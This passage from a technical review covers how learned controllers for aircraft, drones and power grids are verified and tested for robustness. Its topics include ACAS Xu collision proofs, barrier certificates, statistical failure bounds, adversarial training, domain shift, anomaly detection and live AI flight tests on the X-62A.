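None of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties specifies that the aircraft must not collide. Bak and Tran tested directly whether the aircraft avoid collisions, under assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each piece of advice immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

Their method works backwards from the collision. They divide all collision states into small cells and calculate exactly which states one second earlier lead to each cell. They keep only the states in which the networks would give the advice that leads to the collision. To make this check finite, they round positions, headings and speeds before passing them to a network, so one run of the network covers a whole cell. They then repeat the step from the states that remain. A chain of states that reaches back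 to a separation of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km), where the system first becomes active, is a complete path to a collision. If no chain reaches that far, the rounded system is safe.

A path found in this way may exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore made the rounding finer until they found cases in which the original networks, without any rounding, also led to a collision. Sensor noise, slow pilots or an evasive intruder cannot explain these failures. They also proved the rounded system safe for a narrower range of aircraft speeds.

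That proof checks for collisions only once a second. At the model's highest speeds, two aircraft approach each other head-on at 2,400 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so a collision could happen between two checks. Bak and Tran note that larger starting sets would extend the method to continuous time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), which also models an ACAS Xu controller, defines the reachable states over whole time intervals.

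*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) presents two other open-source systems, inspired by early versions of ACAS X, and verifies both with a reachability method. One of them, VerticalCAS, advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the 2026 competition included a version of it. In the competition's test, the aircraft is descending from 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it does so at a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, even if the pilot always responds in the least helpful way allowed. At 22.5 feet per second they proved it only for an average response, and at 25.5 and 28.5 they found violations.

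The violations at the two highest rates reveal little about the network. An aircraft 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5 feet per second will be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even with the strongest upward acceleration in the model, a third of g, so no advice could have met the requirement. The aircraft are also at least 15 seconds apart horizontally throughout the test, so a violation is not yet a near collision.

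### The missing grid

None of the competition's 12 systems is a power grid, and nobody seems to have published a reachability proof for a learned policy on a realistically large grid. The monotone controllers described earlier have stability proofs for grids of any size, but those proofs depend on the restricted form of the neural network and do not bound the voltage or frequency at every step.

Topology control poses other obstacles besides its large number of state variables. The simulator finds the power flows by iteration, so the verification tool has no simple formula to apply to a set of states. Switching also multiplies the cases the tool must track. If an enclosure is so wide that the policy might choose any of 50 actions, the tool must follow 50 different grids, and 125,000 after three such steps. The horizon is also much longer than in the competition. An enclosure that grows by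 1% per step is 64% wider after 50 steps, but more than 10³⁴ times as wide after the 8,000 decisions of a month in RL2Grid.

### Certificates learned as networks

A certificate avoids the long horizon. If a designer can find a function h such that

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state,
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state, and
- h(x) ≥ 0 implies h(next state) ≥ 0 under the policy,

then no run from a starting state ever becomes unsafe. This is a barrier function in discrete time. The third condition concerns a single step, but it applies again at every later step, so the proof covers an unlimited time without any tube.

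In the voltage example, where the policy halves the error at each step, h = 0.05 − |x| works for a limit of ±0.05 p.u., because an error of at most 0.05 now is at most 0.025 at the next step. This h is a small neural network, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For complicated systems, nobody knows a suitable formula, so researchers train a second network to serve as h. The training program samples states and penalises the network wherever a condition fails. A verifier then searches all states for a counterexample. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and resumes training. The same procedure can produce a Lyapunov function, with a condition that its value must decrease over time.

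The trained function is only a guess until the verifier has finished. Even if it satisfies the third condition in 99.9% of sampled states, a run could still leave the safe set through the remaining 0.1%, and the policy might steer towards those states. The verifier therefore has to check the condition everywhere, using a formula that combines the policy, the model of the system and the certificate. If the check fails, the policy may be unsafe, the certificate may be poor, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose.

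According to Marzari and colleagues, such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The designer verifies one step over the whole safe set instead of many linked steps from a limited starting set. This works well for a system with few variables and a long horizon, but for a large grid, covering the whole safe set is harder than verifying the linked steps.

### Requirements that involve time

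Some requirements concern the order or duration of events, and *temporal logic* expresses them exactly. Its two main operators are "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). For example, the formula

G(V < 0.95 → F₍₀,₁.₅₎ V ≥ 0.95)

states that whenever a voltage falls below 0.95 p.u., it must return to at least that level within 1.5 seconds.

A program usually verifies such a formula by translating it into a state machine that records what has happened so far, then analysing the controlled system and the machine together. For the rule that no line may be overloaded for more than two consecutive steps, the machine needs a counter with the values 0, 1 and 2 for each line. Twenty lines give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of these values, not counting voltages or flows. Marzari and colleagues consider formal verification of this kind intractable for large systems or long horizons.

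*Signal temporal logic* also measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. If an aircraft must keep its speed within 5% of a target and its largest error is 3%, the margin is 0.02. A negative margin indicates a violation.

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, used this margin in a filter for a simulated F-16. A policy trained with proximal policy optimisation controlled only the throttle. The model had two variables, airspeed and engine power, with all others fixed at straight and level flight. The formula required the airspeed to be within 5% of the target throughout the last ten seconds of a one-minute run, so it placed no limit on the speed before then.

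The filter predicts the next airspeed with a linear formula, and *conformal prediction* uses the formula's past errors to put a range around each prediction. If 70 of 100 recorded errors are below 2 feet per second, the next error has about a 70% chance of being below 2 feet per second. The method works for any error distribution, but new errors must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. The filter then looks for a throttle setting that keeps the margin positive across the whole range for the next six steps.

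Beirami and Islam compared this filter with the policy alone and with a simpler filter that only limits how fast the throttle can change. They ran each controller 20 times per scenario. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied the formula.

| Scenario | Required accuracy | Policy alone | Rate limit | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% in last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
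| Mild disturbance | 4% in last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate disturbance | 3% in last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong disturbance | 2% in last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The conformal filter clearly helped in the hardest scenario, where it succeeded in 19 runs compared with 12 for the policy alone. Its advantage over the rate limit, 19 runs against 15, could be due to chance.

The probabilistic guarantee is weak, although Beirami and Islam call it strong. They chose ranges that contain the true value only 70% of the time. If errors at different steps were independent, all six predictions would be within range only 0.7⁶, or 12%, of the time. They also recorded the errors under normal conditions but tested the filter under others. They mention that wider ranges can allow for a moderate change in conditions, but the ranges must be wide enough for the change that occurs. The 95% success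 rate was therefore observed in 20 runs and is not guaranteed.

### What clean simulations prove

When a proof is out of reach, engineers can run the policy many times and calculate how high its failure rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

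(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a policy controls a simulated grid for 3,000 months without a failure, the test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the policy fails in less than one month in a thousand. The test covers 250 years of operation and about 24 million decisions, yet 100 grids with that failure rate would together have about one failure every ten months. One failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a thousand. To show a rate below one in ten million, the threshold in the Air Force guidance that Search cites, engineers would need about 30 million runs without a failure.

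The calculation requires independent runs and a policy that does not change after the test. If 3,000 runs reuse the same 20 years of weather, they provide less information than 3,000 independent runs would. If engineers retrain a policy after each failure and repeat the same scenarios, a test without failures may show only that the policy has learned those scenarios.

The bound also applies only to the simulated distribution. Suppose the simulator never disconnects two lines at once, but on the real grid this happens in one month out of 500, and the policy fails whenever it does. The real failure rate is then at least twice the bound calculated from 3,000 simulated months without a failure.

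More structured methods use the data from each step instead of only the outcome of each run. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) study controllers that estimate their position from camera images. They divide the states into cells and count how often the estimate falls into each cell. If the estimate is correct in 930 of 1,000 samples, they model the probability of a correct estimate as a range of roughly 91% to 95% instead of exactly 93%. A model checker then calculates the highest probability, consistent with all the ranges, that the system violates a temporal-logic formula.

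They also estimate, from new data, the probability that a different environment fits these ranges. They might find, for instance, that the environment fits with 90% probability and that, if it does, at least 99% of runs are safe. Since nothing is known about the other 10%, this assures only about an 89% probability that a run is safe. The method treats the policy and the equations of motion as known, and the researchers tested it on a synthetic task and on a toy car that has to climb a hill.

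### Searching for failures

Engineers can also try to make the policy fail. The simplest method is to simulate the system from random starting states, which CORA does before it attempts a proof. If a run violates the requirement, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis, because numerical errors in an ordinary simulation could produce a false violation.

Extreme starting states are often a good choice for finding violations. In the competition's airplane problem, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and took two seconds to find a violation, which occurred after seven controller decisions. Two other tools also found violations within seven seconds. Violations were easy to find because the starting angles extended up to the limit that the controller had to respect.

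An optimiser can search for failures more systematically by using the margin from signal temporal logic as its score. It varies the starting state and the disturbances to shrink the margin until it becomes negative. This works well if small changes have gradual effects, but one more line trip can take a grid from a comfortable margin to a blackout.

The search can itself be a reinforcement-learning problem, in which an adversary chooses disturbances and earns a reward for causing a failure. In *adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues applied to a prototype of ACAS X in 2015, the adversary loses reward for improbable disturbances, so it tends to find the most likely ways to fail. A similar adversary could learn which lines to disconnect on a grid and when. The adversary in the 2020 L2RPN competition chose more or less at random.

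A search that finds no failure does not give a failure rate, because it does not sample disturbances as often as they occur in operation. *Importance sampling* corrects for this when the disturbances' probabilities in operation are known. Suppose an outage occurs in one run out of 1,000, and engineers simulate it in half of their runs. Each failure during an outage then counts as 0.002 of a failure. If the policy fails in 50 out of 1,000 such runs, always during an outage, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 runs to produce 50 failures.

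## Domain shift and training for it

A failure rate measured in a simulator applies to the real system only if the two behave alike. *Domain shift* is any difference between the conditions in which a policy trains and those in which it operates. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) traces these differences to five parts of the control loop: the starting states, the sensors, the execution of commands, the system's response and the reward. Any of these parts may change before deployment, during operation or both.

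Wibowo and colleagues object that researchers often call a method robust after testing only one or a few of these changes. When they tested three common algorithms on a simple grid world, the ranking depended on which part changed. None of the published studies they selected for comparison had tested altered sensors or faulty execution of commands.

The table sorts the shifts that matter for grids and military systems by what an engineer would notice.

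| What changes | Grid example | Defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Large generators retire, so the frequency falls faster after a fault | A drone carries a heavier load than in training |
| Observations | A sensor drifts and reads 1% too high | Ice partly blocks an airspeed sensor |
| Frequency of events | Heatwaves make steep evening peaks common | Missions move to a windier region |
| Network or mission | The operator adds a substation | A policy trained for duels has to escort another aircraft |
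| Opponent | An intruder alters measurements to provoke overloads | An enemy pilot learns to exploit the policy's usual turn |

A change in how often events occur can make a policy fail more often, even if every event also occurred in training. Suppose a policy fails on 10% of days with a steep peak and on 0.1% of other days. If steep peaks go from occurring on 1% of days to 10%, the overall failure rate rises from about 0.2% to 1.1%.

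### Random shifts and chosen attacks

Unlike weather or ageing equipment, an attacker can target the policy's weaknesses. Suppose a controller's output is a weighted sum of 100 measurements, with weights of equal size. If each measurement is wrong by up to 1% in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the output typically moves by about 10 times the effect of a single error. An attacker who chooses the direction of every error can make them all add up, which moves the output by 100 times the effect of a single error.

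Over a small range of inputs, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and its gradient gives the weights. A single-step attack calculates this gradient once and pushes each measurement in the harmful direction. A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) compared the two on a simulated power network with 20 solar installations. The single-step attack lowered the average reward more, but the multi-step attack caused substantially more voltage violations while changing the measurements less than half as much. A designer who compared the attacks by average reward would therefore have prepared for the one that caused fewer violations.

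Learned grid policies have been known to be vulnerable to attacks on their observations since at least 2021. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), such attacks kept lines overloaded for more than eight hours in 24-hour tests, with random noise of the same size as the baseline. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) also separates random disturbances from deliberate attacks, for policies that relieve congested lines. One program imitates natural faults such as missing measurements, another calculates a gradient attack at every step, and a third uses reinforcement learning to choose when and how to attack. Timing matters because a false reading may be harmless at night but cause an overload at the evening peak.

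Simulated runs without failure therefore do not bound the failure rate under attack, because an attacker selects the conditions in which the policy fails.

### Planning for the worst model

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single model of the system with a set of models, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

max over π of min over P in U of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

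Here π is the policy, and P gives the probability of each next state. The *uncertainty set* U contains every version of P that the designer wants to allow for. For a grid, U might cover all line reactances within 10% of their nominal values.

Suppose action A earns 10 points in the expected model and 0 in the worst one, while action B earns 7 and 6. Ordinary training chooses A. A robust policy chooses B, and so earns 3 points fewer whenever the expected model is correct. If these are the only two models and the worst has probability p, A averages 10 − 10p points and B averages 7 − p. B therefore has the better average only if p is above one third, so robustness to a rare condition lowers the average score. But the average is a poor guide if 0 points stands for a blackout, for the same reasons that an average cost is a poor safety limit.

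Finding a robust policy is difficult in general because the worst model depends on everything the policy does. The usual simplification is *rectangularity*, the assumption that the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for any other. The problem then separates into small ones:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s,a) of [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′)]

V(s) is the best return the policy can guarantee from state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A program can solve this equation by repeated substitution, as for an ordinary Markov decision process. Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published this approach in 2005.

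Rectangularity makes a policy too cautious when one unknown quantity affects many states. Suppose a drone's load is either light or heavy for the whole flight. A direct route earns 5 points in the climb and 1 in gusty air with a light load, and 1 in the climb and 5 in gusty air with a heavy load, so the total is always 6. A rectangular set allows the load to be heavy in the climb and light in gusty air, so the calculated worst case is 2. A detour that always earns a total of 4 then looks better, although it is worse with either load.

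The guarantee of 6 points for action B covers only the models in U. If the real system lies outside the set, B may do worse than A. For small departures there is a general bound. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the real probability of any event at the next step differs by at most ε from the probability in some model in U. The policy's return can then fall below its guaranteed value by at most

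γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 3.8 points out of a possible 20. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, it is at most 99 out of a possible 100, so the bound is almost useless over long horizons. A line outage that U does not include is a large departure.

A designer can enlarge U, but this makes the policy more cautious. Alternatively, the designer can use the method of Peper and colleagues, described earlier, to estimate how likely a new environment is to lie inside U. In their two case studies, the method reliably separated familiar environments from shifted ones. Su and colleagues find that power systems researchers commonly use robust reinforcement learning to cope with uncertainty, but that versions that explicitly limit the probability of a violation remain underexplored.

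### Training on many simulators

*Domain randomisation* is easier to combine with deep reinforcement learning, because it needs only a simulator with adjustable settings. Before each run, the training program draws new settings at random. For a grid, these might be line reactances, sensor noise and delays; for a drone, they might be its mass, drag and the wind. The policy trains as usual, learning to maximise its average return over all the settings. Josh Tobin and colleagues popularised the term in 2017, when they trained a program to locate objects in simulated images with random textures and lighting and showed that it also worked on real images.

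Domain randomisation maximises an average, so the policy it trains can choose a different action from a robust policy. If one run in ten uses the worst model in the earlier example, action A averages 9 points and action B averages 6.9, so training favours A. The designer could use the worst model more often, but would have to know which model that is.

Without memory, a policy trained in this way needs a single response that works tolerably for every setting. Memory lets it partly infer the setting from recent observations. For example, a drone that climbs slowly at full power is probably heavy. The policy can do this only for settings that affect the observations before a mistake becomes serious.

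### Training against an opponent

*Adversarial training* searches for harmful conditions instead of drawing them at random. A second policy, the adversary, disturbs the system and receives the negative of the controller's reward, so each learns to exploit the other's weaknesses. The objective has the same max-min form as the robust problem. But the adversary is a trained network too, so it may miss the worst disturbance. A controller that withstands it has passed a hard test but may still fail under a disturbance the adversary didn't find.

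*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) attacked leading entries from the 2020 L2RPN competitions, including two winners, and proposed adversarial training as a defence. The adversaries could disconnect a line only once every 50 steps. The baseline adversaries chose lines at random or favoured those with the largest flows.

A trained attacker is a harder test than a fixed one. *ROAM* (2026) trained policies for moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing the system so that an intruder's knowledge of it becomes outdated. When the attacker was also a trained policy, one performance measure became 2.6 times worse for a defender on a 14-bus grid and 1.9 times worse for another on a 57-bus grid.

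### Drones under attack

In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) combined adversarial training with switching between policies. Their simulated drone had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, whose positions and speeds it received by radio. A research fellowship programme of the UK intelligence community supported the work.

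They trained one policy normally and four against an adversary that controlled part of every command:

executed command = (1 − α) × drone's command + α × adversary's command

The four values of α were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. No policy was the most robust at every attack strength, so Panda and Guo added a program that selects a policy during flight. It favours the policy whose critic's predictions change least under attack and gives more weight to recent results.

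The policies trained with one obstacle. In the test, they faced four while a 50-step gradient attack altered their observations. Panda and Guo report that, across 100 runs, switching improved the average reward by 50%. It produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than adversarial training alone and 10% more than another robust method. The safety gain over adversarial training was therefore small, and the number of conflicts varied more from run to run with switching.

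In a separate test, the attacker falsified the drone's position, and switching again earned the highest reward. But the position error was only 0.04 to 0.06 units on a route of about 13 units, and the drone had a protective radius of 1.5 units, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who tries to move a drone across a border.

The selection program is also difficult to use in practice because it requires a measure of how much the attack has changed each critic's predictions. The researchers could calculate this because they created the attack themselves, but a drone in flight has no clean readings for comparison.

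Panda and Guo call their method "antifragile", meaning that it improves under attack, and offer a proof that its expected reward keeps rising. The proof differentiates both sides of an inequality, which is invalid because a quantity can fall while staying above a rising lower bound. Their argument better supports the weaker claim that the program comes to prefer the best available policy if the attack stays the same for long enough.

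### Adapting to new load patterns

*Online adaptation* changes the controller during operation. The controller can switch between fixed policies, re-estimate quantities such as the drone's mass, or continue training its network. Further training is the most flexible, but proofs about the old network don't carry over once its weights change. All forms need time to collect data from the new conditions. An estimator that gives each new reading a weight of 10% closes only 65% of the gap between its old estimate and the new value after ten steps. At five minutes per step, that takes 50 minutes, long after Grid2Op would have disconnected an overloaded line.

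Adapting a policy's inputs without changing its weights may be enough to handle domain shift. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) trained policies with proximal policy optimisation, fixed their weights and then made the loads more variable. With uncorrected load estimates, the policies survived for an average of 2,894 of 3,000 steps over 50 tests, and 90% of the tests ran to the end. Correcting the estimates during operation reduced their typical error from 6.5 to 4.8 MW. The share of steps with a transmission warning fell by about 17%, from 3.8% to roughly 3.2%, and early failures became less frequent. The correction mattered less under the original loads, where nearly every run survived without it.

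*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) found that robustness to new load patterns can also use up resources when policies adjust computing capacity to demand. A policy trained on irregular demand had no violations when demand was constant, periodic or steadily rising, but 13.7 with bursts and 19.1 with sudden surges. Another algorithm had only 8.1 violations with bursts, but generally kept more capacity running. The paper calls this extra resource use a "transfer tax", which is like the 3 points that the robust policy gives up by choosing action B. A well-tuned fixed rule did better than many of the learned policies under shifted demand.

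### Graph networks and unfamiliar grids

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot run on a grid with more substations. A *graph neural network* avoids this by applying the same small calculation at every node:

new hᵢ = σ(A hᵢ + B × sum of hⱼ over the neighbours j of node i)

Here hᵢ is a list of numbers that describes node i, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and A and B are learned weights. Because A and B are the same for every node, the network can process 14 nodes or 118 without changing them.

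A network that can run on a new grid may still make poor decisions there. Each application of the formula passes information one connection further, so after three rounds a node has information from nodes up to three connections away. That may cover much of a 14-bus grid but only part of a 118-bus one. An outage can redirect power across the whole grid, so a policy trained on a small grid may miss an outage's distant effects on a larger one. Engineers must also choose what counts as a node. *Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* found that this choice affected robustness as well as learning.

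Transfer has received little testing. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes its experiment as the first to test whether graph networks generalise topology control to configurations outside their training data. The one-step shield described earlier ran on other grids without retraining, but unshielded policies survived just as long on the largest of them.

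### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No training programme covers every shift, so a controller also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar conditions. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that more data would not remove, such as the movement of clouds over solar panels. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, so it is the kind that should trigger an alarm.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, estimates epistemic uncertainty by training several critics and measuring how much their predictions differ. The score is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. For example, three critics that predict returns of 9, 10 and 11 give a score of 0.67, while predictions of 2, 10 and 18 give 42.7. The full method compares whole distributions of returns instead of single numbers.

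Zhang tested the method on a simulated low-voltage network with 907 buses. The unfamiliar days included heavy loads with little renewable power, excess renewable generation, household demand recorded in London and false sensor data. The table compares the critics' disagreement with standard detectors that measure how unusual an input is. The separation score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar day scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar days that trigger an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar days.

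| Detector | Separation | False alarms | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between critics | 0.986 | 5.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Density of training data | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Distance to nearest training data | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Distance from the training average | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The detectors were almost equally good at recognising unfamiliar days, but the critics' disagreement also indicated how badly the policy would perform. An unusual day can be harmless, and the standard detectors do not measure its effect on the policy's performance.

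A false-alarm rate of 5.8% can mean that most alarms are false. If one day in 100 is unfamiliar, 10,000 days include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also raises about 574 false alarms on the other 9,900 days, so 86% of its alarms are false. Operators may learn to ignore such a detector if each alarm requires their attention. If an alarm only switches control to a slower automatic controller, false alarms do little harm.

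In Zhang's system, a conventional optimiser takes control when a detector raises an alarm. With the alarm threshold set to miss 10% of harmful states in a separate calibration set, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost. With the threshold set to miss 20%, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. Handing over the same share of episodes at random would remove roughly 76% and 62%, if the optimiser eliminated all the excess in those episodes. The detector therefore helped, but much of the reduction came from using the optimiser so often. An operator whose optimiser is fast enough might reasonably use it all the time.

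The fallback should not depend on the assumption that has failed. An optimiser that reads attacked sensors will plan for a false state, so it needs independent measurements. If the grid's dynamics have changed, the optimiser needs an updated model. The system also needs a rule for returning control, such as waiting until the score has stayed low for several minutes, or it may switch back and forth.

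Detection of attacks is less certain than detection of unusual weather. In Zhang's tests on another network, false sensor data generally increased the disagreement between the critics. But these attacks were designed to lower the predicted return or raise the predicted cost. An attacker who knows about the detector could also try to keep the critics in agreement, which Zhang did not test.

### Shifts caused by deployment

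Learned controllers can cause a shift themselves, because each is part of the others' environment. Suppose a voltage policy, trained alone, corrects half of the voltage error at each step. Five copies at the same bus, each responding exactly as it did in training, would together subtract 2.5 times the error. The voltage would then swing more widely at each step, as it does under a single controller with too steep a slope.

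Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied a different effect of this kind in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper. In their simulated grid, generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which represent groups of customers, decide how much to consume. None of these operators is a trained policy. At each turn, the program selects one operator at random, and that operator usually picks an action with a high payoff but occasionally a poor one. "AI" operators choose from all possible actions, while the others choose only from actions close to their current one.

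The researchers gave this wider choice to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each type and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each number. With few AI operators, total welfare rose slowly towards its maximum, near zero on the model's scale. With more, it rose faster, but more runs then fell towards a poor equilibrium. In the baseline simulations, this equilibrium was at about −4.5 million, and no run that reached it recovered. The paper is inconsistent about whether the grid was still stable with six AI operators of each type.

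Tapia and colleagues explain that a poor choice from a wide range of options can cause a swing too large for the next operators to correct. Operators with few options make only small mistakes, so they act as a buffer. In RAND's popular account, operators without AI struggle to understand and respond to the others' unexpected moves, but the paper did not find this. Three other advantages of AI (deciding faster, communicating more reliably and choosing the best action more often) did not cause the decline.

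The simulations are better evidence about the effects of a wide range of actions than about the effects of AI, because runs fell to the poor equilibrium even in the baseline version, where every operator had the full range of actions and none had AI. The researchers also could not fully reproduce the earlier model on which they based their own. They describe their findings as suggestive and recommend human oversight or limits on the actions of AI operators. When they restricted AI operators to small changes, the runs settled at about −970,000, which is far better than −4.5 million but worse than the average of about −15,000 with one AI operator of each type. A filter could easily enforce such a limit on a learned policy, but it would also slow the policy's response to a real emergency.

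## Evidence from flight tests and grid trials

The most direct test of transfer is to run a policy on the real aircraft or grid. Fortune (2024) quotes Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". American teams have flown learned controllers, which they call AI agents, on a full-size fighter since December 2022, and the Swedish manufacturer Saab has since done the same. Most public information about these flights comes from press releases and briefings, which seldom include the training method or the number of failed attempts. Published grid trials are rarer, and in most of them the policy does not operate equipment.

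### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme began in simulation. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that DARPA wanted to find out whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. At the first event, in November 2019, the agents struggled simply to fly, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. In the final on 20 August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems won all five fights against a pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Heron had trained it by deep reinforcement learning on at least four billion examples. The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that won only 55% of such fights would win five in a row about 5% of the time.

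In December 2022, the programme moved to the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues later tested Guardrails with a human pilot. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), different agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew the aircraft over several days. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot could take control. *VISTA X-62 ADVANCING AUTONOMY AND CHANGING THE FACE OF AIR POWER*, a manufacturer's release on 50 Sky Shades, reports that AI controlled the aircraft for more than 17 hours, probably during these first flights.

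DARPA acknowledged differences between flight and simulation but did not describe them. Shield AI, which had bought Heron, gives one example in *Autonomy for the World*. Its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, so pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance to the target. Engineers added this limit to the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

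The X-62A first fought a crewed F-16 in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the agent began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, the safety pilot would have just over a second to react to a collision course at that distance. A safety pilot alone would therefore be a weak defence against a sudden error at close range.

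The aircraft also had automatic "safety trips" that defined the permitted flight envelope and helped prevent collisions, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Kohler reports that the pilots never used their safety switch during the dogfights, and an official claimed that the agents broke no training rules. Neither account reports how many times a safety trip activated. If the trips often corrected the agent, the lack of pilot takeovers would be due more to the trips than to the policy.

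The team also changed the software throughout the campaign. The War Zone reports that it changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights, which took place in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and updated the flight control laws overnight. Crews could also switch between versions of an agent in the air, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). The team could therefore correct mistakes quickly, but no single version flew all 21 flights.

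The training method is only partly public. Shield AI (2025) says that its agent had extensive reinforcement-learning training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes training with rewards over "billions" of simulations but does not distinguish between developers. It also reports that the AI consistently beat human pilots in early simulations, which had no rules against overloading the airframe. Engineers added those rules before the live flights.

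Officials refused to say who won the live dogfights, citing national security. The magazine places the 21 flights before the dogfights, but official accounts count the dogfights among them. By May 2024, the X-62A had made only about two dozen similar flights since its first dogfight, according to Fortune. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat for one of them, on 2 May, while the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour.

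### Missile evasion and live sensors

HAVE REMY, a project of the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin, tested whether agents could learn to evade missiles in simplified simulations and then do so in a real aircraft, the X-62A. According to Aerospace America, which gives the fullest account, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them by domain randomisation. The best agents moved on to increasingly detailed simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A over about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and gave the agent control. They took back control once the agent had dodged the simulated missile, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters.

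Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and billions of simulated training missions. According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, the agents pulled just under 6 g, close to the aircraft's limit, and no pilot had to intervene. The lack of interventions fits the procedure described by Aerospace America if no agent exceeded the safety parameters, or if Lockheed Martin did not count a planned handover as an intervention. None of these accounts mentions reinforcement learning. The agents could have been trained on simulated missions with that method or with another, such as an evolutionary search for network weights.

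To turn left, one agent surprised the crew by banking right and pushing the nose away from the cockpit side, which produced negative g and lifted them out of their seats. A load limit that capped only positive g would have allowed this. The participants did not describe the manoeuvre as a failure, and pilots may have to accept unfamiliar tactics if they want an agent to find better ones. But it shows why limits on comfort or physical tolerance have to be specified before training.

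The participants said the aim was to test the training method, not to avoid every missile, since some scenarios made escape impossible. They all judged the transfer to real flight successful, but published neither a survival rate nor a measure of how closely the flights matched the simulations. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) says the onboard AI "detected the missile", but no real missile was in the air, so the tests don't show whether the AI could detect one with real sensors.

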